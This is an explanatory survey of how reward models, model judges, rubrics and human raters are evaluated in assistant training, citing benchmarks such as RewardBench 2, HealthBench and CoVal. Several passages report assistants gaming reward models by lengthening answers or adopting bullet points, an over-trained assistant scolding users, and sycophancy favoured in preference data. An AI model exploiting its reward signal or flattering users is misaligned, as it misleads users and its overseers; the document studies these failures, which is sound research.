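Training an assistant is expensive, so developers want to check the reward model first. The standard test has the reward model score responses of known quality and counts how often the best response scores highest. RewardBench used pairs of responses, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. As reward models improved, many scored above 90 per cent, and RewardBench could no longer distinguish between them.

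RewardBench 2 provides four responses to most of its 1,865 prompts, so guessing scores 25 per cent. About 70 per cent of the prompts are previously unused questions that people had put to chatbots. Five categories cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". In a sixth, several answers are equally right, as when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any of the right ones, since training on a strong preference for green, say, would produce an assistant that always answered green. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench.

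Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicted how well it worked in use. They first had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt and used each reward model to pick the best one, a method called best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

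Results were much less predictable in training, where the team ran PPO with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good assistants, and some of the top scorers hardly helped. The reward models that failed had been built on a different branch of the same model family from the assistant, or trained on a different mixture of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a developer should use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one from its own model, rather than simply download the top scorer.

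Other researchers have found the same weakness. In Frick, Li and colleagues' *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reward models that scored best on the first RewardBench tended to give worse results in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes and found that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better assistant. When the reward model had 7 billion parameters, the assistant's reward rose largely because its answers got longer, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

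In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same assistant separately with two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The reward models had almost identical scores on RewardBench 2 (87.9 and 88.5, on pairs). The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one assistant improved and the other's performance collapsed.

Lai and colleagues think the second reward model often gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly picks the kinder reply, but because it has bullet points. An assistant trained on such verdicts can learn to write bullet points. On RewardBench 2, 37 per cent of the second model's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference reasons, compared with 20 per cent for the first. Two reward models are too few to prove the explanation,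 and another AI model both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. There is better evidence from a further experiment, in which the researchers trained new reward models to get the reasons right as well as the verdict, and the resulting assistants improved across several kinds of task.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, though Shang and colleagues show that some do more harm than others. In their analysis, training can get stuck on a mediocre response that the assistant already writes often, because a common response is reinforced more strongly than a rare, better one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score can then speed up learning. The proof covers only a single prompt and a much simpler system than a language model. The researchers also used the idea to build measures that weight mistakes by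 their likely harm. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

These findings make sense because each test uses the reward model differently. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model chooses among 16 responses from a fixed model. In training, the assistant changes in whatever direction raises its score, so it will eventually produce responses unlike any in the benchmark, including ones that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

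### Skywork-Reward-V2: human checking and machine labelling

Better data might give better reward models. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and set out to correct them with a small amount of human work. Over 99 per cent of the comparisons contained prompts or responses written by language models.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, language models described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from the answer, and how to decide between the two responses. Annotators then chose between the responses under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and other AI models, and had to search when the decision depended on facts, but they remained responsible for the final choice.

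The team tested a reward model against these human verdicts to find its errors. For each error, a program retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A group of language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team then trained the reward model on the machine labels and tested it against the human ones again, which began the next round.

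In the second stage, the team replaced the annotators with another reward model, trained only on the human judgements. A pair kept its original label if this model and either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. About 26 million pairs remained.

Liu and colleagues put the number of human-verified pairs at fewer than 500,000. The actual number was probably much lower, since nine months at their stated weekly rate would give about 100,000. Each pair cost between 10 and 70 cents.

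The team released eight reward models, seven of them trained only on these pairs. The eighth, an experimental model with 8 billion parameters, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. It had the highest average score across seven benchmarks, 88.6, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The best of the other seven, also with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 and scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2. An early version of that model beat the previous record after training on only 290,000 of the curated pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the original data had barely improved results.

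Further experiments on the first round suggest that the human contribution was essential. When language models filtered the data without human examples, the average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3. But the annotators needed support to make much difference:

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
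| The same, plus the language models' description of the pair | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 3.2 |

The first row resembles much ordinary preference collection, and it did little good. (The three conditions used different sets of pairs, which the team had checked were of similar quality.)

The new reward models also worked in training. A Llama model that had learned only by imitation averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with an older Skywork reward model of 27 billion parameters raised its average to 34.4. With the new reward model that averaged 85.8 on the reward-model benchmarks, it reached 40.9, slightly above Meta's own finished version at 40.2. A new reward model with 4 billion parameters raised it to 38.2, more than the old 27-billion-parameter one did, although the two reward models scored almost the same on RewardBench 2 (75.5 and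 75.3).

These results don't fit easily with Malik and colleagues' advice about shared origins. The reward model that worked best for the Llama model was built on Llama, but it was also the best of the four tested for training a Qwen model, which comes from a different company. Its training data didn't come from the assistants it was used to train, either. Perhaps a large and varied enough set of training data makes up for both mismatches, or perhaps the tests differ too much to compare. Malik and colleagues averaged results over nine tasks that included mathematics and coding, while Liu and colleagues used chat benchmarks that rely on model judges, which may favour the same kinds of answers as the models that labelled the data.

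The method also mostly avoids disagreement between raters. Annotators followed a guideline for each pair, whereas other projects would have asked for their own preference. They prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences and that one reward model may be unable to represent conflicting ones. Given the short and long answers, their pipeline would probably settle on one or discard the pair.

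## How do models grade other models?

The language models that helped to label Skywork's comparisons acted as judges. A developer can set up a judge by writing instructions, whereas a reward model needs a training run. The instructions describe what to look for and how to give the verdict. The user's prompt and one or more responses follow, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer (one the developer already considers good). The judge usually returns text, often with its reasons first, and a program extracts the verdict, which may be a letter, a number, or a yes or no.

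A program can also read the probabilities that the judge assigns to the possible answers. If the judge assigns 55 per cent to A and 45 per cent to B, the choice was close, which the answer "A" alone would not show.

### Choosing a format

For a pairwise choice, the judge reads both responses to the owner of the houseplant business and picks the better one. This suits a comparison between two models and produces the kind of data that reward models train on. Comparing is also easier than scoring, at least for people. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) notes that human evaluators often agree more when they compare. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of responses, and sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 pairs.

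Absolute scoring, for instance from 1 to 10, requires only 16 scores for the same 16 responses. This format suits reinforcement learning. However, the judge has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7, and it may weigh a warm tone against correct arithmetic differently on the next prompt.

Yes-or-no classification works well for finding one behaviour in a very large number of responses. A developer might ask a grader model whether each response praises a plan without checking its costs, then report the percentage that do. The percentage is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure severity, so a response with one unearned compliment counts as much as a page of flattery.

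In rubric scoring, the judge answers several yes-or-no questions about a response, and a program adds up the points. This method works best when an expert can list in advance what a good answer should contain. It is less suited to qualities of the whole response, since a eulogy could meet every item on a list and still be lifeless.

### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues developed at Anthropic in 2022, strongly influenced the use of model judges to train assistants. They started with an assistant trained on human feedback solely to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests.

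1. The assistant answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. In the researchers' example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app.
2. The researchers ask the assistant to criticise its own answer under one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. It replies that the advice would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer accordingly. They repeat the criticism and rewriting until they have four revisions.
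4. They train a base model to imitate the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.
5. This new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
6. A judge, typically a base model, receives the conversation, a principle and both answers as a multiple-choice question. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
7. The researchers train a reward model on the judge's verdicts on 182,831 pairs, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

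The researchers trained the reward model on the judge's probabilities, which worked much better than recording only the winner. When they had the judge reason in writing first, it chose more accurately, but its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100 per cent. They therefore limited them to between 40 and 60 per cent, so that training encouraged a gap of at most 0.41 between two rewards. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

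Many of the written criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. With large models, skipping the criticism made almost no difference.

Crowd workers found the finished assistant significantly more harmless than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model feedback, because the human judgements were collected when workers still rewarded evasive replies, before Anthropic changed its instructions for the final comparison. An assistant trained on human judgements collected under the new instructions might have done as well. Too much training produced an assistant that scolded users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

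People still wrote the principles, 42,496 of the harmful prompts and the worked examples that the judge saw. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a wider group of people should redevelop them.

### What developers say now

In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had used both human and AI feedback to make Claude Opus 4.5 helpful, honest and harmless, as it later did for Opus 4.6. By July 2026, it described the aim for Claude Opus 5 as behaviour that matches the values in Claude's constitution, the company's published account of how the model should behave. Anthropic doesn't name the training techniques in that passage. OpenAI uses its Model Spec in a similar way in training.

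Anthropic also uses a model to score adherence to the constitution in its automated behavioural audit before release. The constitution therefore guides training and sets the standard for testing. Anthropic tries to keep training and testing separate by using different prompts, tools and detailed scenarios in its evaluations. This should catch an assistant that has only learned the training scenarios, but if the constitution omits something important, training and testing could both miss it.

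### A rubric for the houseplant plan

A judge given a long document has to work out what it implies for each prompt, whereas a developer who writes a rubric does this in advance. Suppose a developer writes four criteria for the houseplant plan, worth up to 20 points, with a penalty for unsupported praise. The table shows these criteria applied to the honest and flattering responses and to two others. The mixed response calculates the loss and suggests a higher price, but also calls the market promising. The cautious response tells the owner to keep her job but does not identify the loss.

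| Criterion | Points | Honest | Flattering | Mixed | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that each box would lose £3 | +10 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Advises her to keep her job for now | +6 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Suggests a way to remove the loss | +4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Calls the market promising without evidence | −8 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total | | 20 | −8 | 6 | 6 |
| Score (total divided by 20) | | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

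The mixed and cautious responses get the same score for different reasons. A developer could see from the verdicts, but not from the score alone, that the mixed response needs less praise and the cautious one needs some arithmetic. The tie also depends on the weights. With a penalty of 3 instead of 8, the mixed response would score 0.55 and easily beat the cautious one.

Some developers word the negative criterion positively ("avoids calling the market promising without evidence") and award 8 points for meeting it, which raises the maximum to 28. The four responses stay in the same order, but the flattering one now scores 0. A blank reply would score 0.29 instead of 0, because it doesn't call the market promising.

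The wording of a criterion determines how much the judge has to work out for itself. A judge applying "Identifies errors in the plan's figures" would have to find the errors first, but with "States that each box would lose £3" it only has to check whether the response says this, because the person who wrote the rubric has already done the subtraction. A fairly weak judge could therefore grade work it couldn't have done, as long as somebody capable wrote the criteria.

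But the judge scores only the listed criteria, so a response could meet all three positive ones, advise the owner to borrow against her house, and still score 1.00.

### HealthBench

OpenAI used this approach in HealthBench, a public test of how models answer health questions, released in May 2025. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it. The test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Each criterion adds up to 10 points, or subtracts points if the answer would mislead the user. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the conversations came partly from models and partly from people trying to provoke bad answers.

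In HealthBench, a benchmark for health AI systems, the model under test answers the last message in a conversation. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned out of the maximum possible (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

To check this judge, OpenAI compared it with doctors on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer refers an emergency appropriately. The doctors supplied 60,896 grades on 29,511 cases. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), they marked the criterion as met 77 per cent of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would match their grades equally often.

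The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It averages the judge's separate scores for "met" and "not met", each of which is lowered by false alarms and misses. The useless judge would get about 0.44. GPT-4.1 got 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-generated medical summaries, obtained 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases.

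That is well short of perfect, but the doctors also disagreed with one another, on 22.5 per cent of cases and on 30 per cent of those about whether the answer sought missing context. When two doctors disagree, a judge can match only one of them, so even an ideal judge would match only about 89 per cent of their grades. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also uses agreement between doctors as its yardstick, with two separate groups of doctors making the same 82,500 rubric decisions.

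A model judge can appear much more accurate when the grading standard is clearer. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two doctors assessed 197 HealthBench items and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4.1 matched the final verdict on 95.9 per cent. These were probably easier cases, because the researchers had discarded five items with conflicting rubrics and the first two doctors agreed on nearly everything. Neither this result nor OpenAI's comparison, which used only the 34 shared criteria, establishes how well GPT-4.1 applies the tens of thousands of criteria written for individual conversations.

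Other developers now use HealthBench with their own judges. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 grade Claude Opus 5, which scored 67.1 per cent, or 57.8 per cent after an adjustment that penalises long answers. The doctors' check of GPT-4.1 as a judge doesn't automatically apply to other judges. Rubrics with many positive criteria can also favour longer answers, which have more chances to meet them. This may help explain why, according to The Decoder, GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model outscored doctors on the test, even though doctors had written the criteria.

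### Training on rubric scores

A rubric score is a number, so it can also serve as a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Language models wrote a rubric for each prompt, usually after seeing a reference answer, and labelled every criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, a 7-billion-parameter assistant wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini scored them.

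The judge worked in one of two ways. It either checked each criterion separately, after which a program added up the weights, or read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The second method worked better overall, although it gives up the itemised total that makes a rubric easy to inspect. Compared with a judge that gave scores from 1 to 10 without a rubric or a reference answer, it improved results by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. (These are relative gains, not percentage points.)

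In a further experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. This helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
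| A rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a model-written rubric added about 8 points, and giving it both added 12. Much of the benefit came from telling the judge more about the answer it should look for, in either form. Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric method did significantly better than scoring against a reference answer, but the gap between 31.7 and 32.0 hardly supports that.

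Changing the details of the rubrics had only small effects on the score. In a separate set of runs, removing the pitfalls left it unchanged at 37.2 per cent. The researchers suspect that models are poor at writing pitfalls because doing so requires anticipating how an assistant will go wrong. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8 per cent, and using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. But a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did badly.

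Model-written rubrics can repeat mistakes in the prompt. One scientific question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably meaning emulsifiers. The rubric marks an explanation of immulcifiers as important, with a weight of 4, compared with 5 for the correct answer. An assistant might lose points for noting the mistake.

Some of the improvement on HealthBench may reflect answers that suit one particular judge, because GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards in training and graded the main evaluation. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because its questions have known correct answers, but the gain there was much smaller. The experiments covered only medicine and science. Still, rubrics may be useful even where a program can check the result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in mathematics that uses them to penalise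 faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### CoVal: rubrics from the public

Medical criteria can draw on professional knowledge, but many questions about an assistant's behaviour fall outside any profession's expertise. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain criteria from the public. They drew on a ranking study that OpenAI ran for its Model Spec, with about 1,000 participants from 19 countries. After each ranking, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. The prompts were artificial but contentious, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy.

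Language models removed unusable criteria, such as "I like this" or a demand that a response both stay neutral and take a side. This left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, which the team released in two versions. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt and keeps the disagreements between participants. For example, on a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted relevant Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. For the core version, language models and human reviewers merged duplicates and kept up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that seemed compatible.

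The core score is the share of criteria that a response meets. The full version weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it. A participant's own criterion, rated 10, therefore counts as much as a ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. The formula gives some extra weight to criteria that more people rated, but one person who rates a criterion highly still has considerable influence.

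Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted what people preferred. They took 140 of the prompts and showed people three responses to each: the earlier favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and one rewritten to be generally clearer and more helpful. Of the 982 participants, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297, from 31 countries, were new.

When participants preferred one response to another, they preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The result was similar for the new participants, so the criteria reflected more than the tastes of the people who wrote them, though not very much about any one person. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, matching the order of about 75 per cent of pairs. Averaging cancels out some individual differences,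 and a rubric made from averaged ratings should predict an average best. Large gaps in score predicted preferences much more reliably than small ones, for which predictions were close to chance.

The four core criteria did as well as the full set, and a developer can read them quickly. But shortening the list also removes minority views, and the remaining criteria can still conflict. When a parent wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one core criterion requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, while another requires the assistant to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Someone who objects to either criterion can remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes, which is hard to do with a reward model's single number. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and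 warn that training on the score could produce long answers that meet the criteria only superficially.

### Why developers use model judges, and where people remain

Commey estimates that a thousand human evaluations cost at least $1,000 and take several days, while a thousand by a model judge cost $10 to $50 and take a few hours. These are rough figures drawn from earlier studies, but even if they are wrong by a factor of five, some uses of rubrics would be impractical with human graders. Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set, for example, averages 7.5 criteria per prompt, so checking each criterion for 16 responses to every prompt would take about 2.4 million verdicts.

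A model judge can also cover material that people would never have time to read. To review the training of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had another Claude model summarise roughly 1.5 million episodes. Claude models then read about 400 in full, and a person examined their noteworthy claims directly.

Another attraction of model judges is consistency. A model judge doesn't get tired, and the developer can give every copy the same instructions. When the instructions change, the developer can have the judge regrade old responses instead of pooling ratings made under different guidelines. Bai and colleagues also wanted this flexibility, so they could change a principle without collecting new human judgements of harm. But a biased judge will apply its bias just as consistently, a problem covered in a later section.

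People mostly contribute their judgement before and after the grading. Doctors wrote HealthBench's criteria and supplied the grades used to check its judge. Even the model-written rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments worked best when the model had a good answer to start from. People also check samples of the verdicts and settle disputes, as the third doctor did for the 197 HealthBench items. Some disputes have no correct answer. A judge can check whether a response includes Islamic context or avoids religious commentary, but somebody has to decide which should earn points.

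## How far can human ratings be trusted, and what makes them better?

Developers train reward models on human ratings and check model judges against them, so flaws in the ratings can affect both. The simplest test is to give two people the same responses to rate and count how often they agree.

### Agreement and chance

Counting how often raters agree can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check the same 100 responses for flattery. Each flags 10, but only 4 of these are the same. They agree on 88 responses, but 84 of those are ones that neither flagged.

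| | Second rater flags | Second rater doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 4 | 6 |
| First rater doesn't flag | 6 | 84 |

The raters agree on 88 responses, which sounds good. But if each had flagged 10 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, namely one that both flagged and 81 that neither did. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

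A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. These raters got only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. When one of them flagged a response, the other flagged it just 40 per cent of the time.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is. If each rater had flagged 50 responses and they had still agreed on 88, kappa would be 0.76. Correcting for chance agreement can also reverse the ranking of two groups of raters. The screened raters for InstructGPT in 2022 agreed on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement was 50 per cent. The doctors who checked HealthBench's judge in 2025 agreed more often, in 77.5 per cent of cases. But they marked 77 per cent of criteria as met, so chance would produce about 65 per cent agreement, and their kappa was only about 0.36.

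For larger groups of raters, researchers often use a related measure, Fleiss' kappa. The practitioner's post *measure your rater reliability* (2026) suggests calculating it for single queries as well as for the whole dataset, which would show where raters disagree.

Simple kappa treats a small difference between two ratings as a complete disagreement. In *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), 13 practitioners scored how much various engineering practices improve software. Pairs of them gave identical scores 73.56 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.4. When the researchers also counted scores one level apart as agreement, the figures rose to 86.38 per cent and 0.69. In *BenchBrowser* (2026), ten people judged whether test questions were relevant to a topic. Most of their disagreements were also small, between "relevant" and "partially relevant", so the raters differed mainly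 in how strict they were.

### Three causes of disagreement

Suppose three raters mark down the honest response about the houseplant business. Ana is in a hurry and doesn't notice that each box loses £3. Ben notices, but he thinks "helpful" in the guide means encouraging. Carla understands both the plan and the guide, but she believes an assistant shouldn't tell an adult to keep her job. Ana made a mistake and needs more time, while Ben needs a better guide. Carla has a different view of how an assistant should behave, and training in the task wouldn't give her a reason to change it.

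The developer can't distinguish these cases using the votes alone. If it gave everyone the same task a week later, Ana might well choose differently, but Ben and Carla would probably make the same choices again. Someone would have to ask Ben and Carla for their reasons to tell their cases apart.

Unclear instructions can produce disagreement even among people who know the subject. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight authors and members of their research group judged whether papers bore out predictions about future research. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.135 on the 30 items that at least two of them rated. They received brief instructions, whereas the study's model judge had a description of each score and examples. The researchers think some of the disagreement may come from differences in how people understood the task.

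A better rating guide won't always help. Microsoft's *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that many criteria have several valid interpretations, so more than one rating of the same response can be reasonable. A dataset that keeps only one "correct" rating makes some reasonable raters and model judges look wrong.

### Ratings without opinions

People also answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964, Converse found that when people were asked the same political question months apart, many gave answers that varied almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should look for non-attitudes before deciding how to combine ratings, because these answers reflect no preference.

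The researchers checked how consistently people rated similar items in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful prompts are, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. However, a further check on 43,933 PRISM pairs gave 55 per cent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs one counts. Some differences may also have been justified, since only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts and responses.

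The clearest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the cases by their likely cause:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because nothing in the content could explain the difference.
- In 14, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot. One person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which can seem either balanced or evasive.
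- They put 4 down to a failure of the rating process, such as not reading the response. One rater gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt.
- The last case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

The researchers chose these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't show how often raters lack an opinion. The categories are also matters of judgement. For example, the person who scored a greeting at 10 may have done so by mistake.

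Wording affected ratings too. PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts meant to be equivalent, but 16.7 per cent of the time a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but 7.9 per cent of the time raters scored it at least 15 points lower than the other. These results come from only seven pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

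Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the final labels. For each rater, they compared how much scores varied within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of that rater's scores. A rater with settled views on a topic should vary less within it. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the other half. Because the less consistent raters were also more lenient, adding more of the same raters wouldn't remove the effect, whereas random inconsistency would tend to average out.

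The researchers simulated panels of five raters, in which the majority decided whether a prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority label on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The filter was drastic, since it removed the less consistent half of the raters. The label changed on 17 prompts when panels included only the more consistent half, and on 11 when they included only the less consistent half. Many of these prompts were probably close to 50, where almost any change in the pool of raters could change the label.

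Careful raters can also score worse on the measure of steadiness. Prompts on one topic can differ greatly in harm, so a rater who reads each one closely may give more varied ratings than one who considers the whole topic dangerous. The study doesn't establish that the steadier raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less steady ones would improve a reward model.

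Inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among raters who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently. The researchers also couldn't use age, education, politics or personality to predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't solve the problem by selecting raters on those traits.

### What raters are for

Whether disagreement among raters is a problem depends on why the developer asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension view, they apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under the evidence view, they supply information about something outside the company, such as a fact or the public's opinion. Under the authority view, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the people it affects.

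| View | Who should rate | What disagreement means | How to combine the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misjudged what the designers want | One verdict, which the designers can overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Someone is wrong | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | The public is divided, which is what the developer wanted to learn | Keep the proportions |
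| Authority | A random, representative group | The group has a dispute to settle | A fair procedure, perhaps majority vote |

The InstructGPT paper openly takes the extension view: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time. Coyne contrasts this with a 2022 Anthropic paper, which he places under the evidence view. Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter them by agreement. The two companies could have obtained the same level of agreement but cared about it for opposite reasons.

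Coyne thinks many projects mix incompatible roles for raters. If a company wants to learn what the public finds offensive but dismisses raters who disagree with its staff, it will mostly learn what its staff find offensive. Vague instructions have a similar effect. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could judge by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. If raters interpreted this differently, the reward model learned from a mixture of these standards. A company may also say that the public decided while keeping most of the control, which could make it seem less responsible for harm than it is.

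Coyne recommends choosing a role separately for each aspect of a response. For the houseplant plan, the £3 loss is a matter of fact, however many people vote for the flattering response. How bluntly to tell the owner is more a matter of taste, on which a developer might reasonably consult the public or set its own policy.

### What sways raters

Raters can agree closely and still favour the wrong responses. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for biases in hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public set of comparisons. They labelled features of the responses, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice while controlling for the others. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. The crowd workers who rated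 the responses also held the conversations, so the beliefs were generally the rater's own.

Sharma and colleagues found that raters were also more likely to prefer truthful responses. But both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one.

Later work suggests the effect is real but uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined hh-rlhf, along with comparisons from Chatbot Arena and the Community Alignment dataset, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the effect varied in size between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This matters for the earlier result because users are often right, in which case an accurate answer also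 matches their beliefs. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) had models write responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements of errors, so asking raters to count mistakes doesn't fully correct for the appeal of a confident answer. In their overall preference scores, raters gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes a model disproportionately more assertive.

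This suggests that, for the houseplant plan, a response that confidently called the business profitable might get a higher rating than one that said, correctly but with some hesitation, that the figures didn't seem to add up.

Length and formatting may also sway raters, but the effect is hard to isolate. A longer answer often contains more useful information, and a list can be easier to follow, so a preference for either isn't necessarily a mistake. A fair test would have to vary the length or formatting while keeping the content the same. The earlier examples, in which training produced longer answers or rewarded bullet points, concern reward models and don't by themselves prove that people share the bias.

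### The conditions of the work

Some errors come from raters' working conditions. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* summarises Guardian interviews in which raters described unreasonably short deadlines, unclear instructions and too little training. Some had to assess medical answers that they weren't qualified to judge. The article's author, who had done similar work for several companies, also found the time too short for considered answers. These accounts don't measure the effect on accuracy, but a rater with no medical training and little time may rely on a confident tone because it is the easiest thing to notice.

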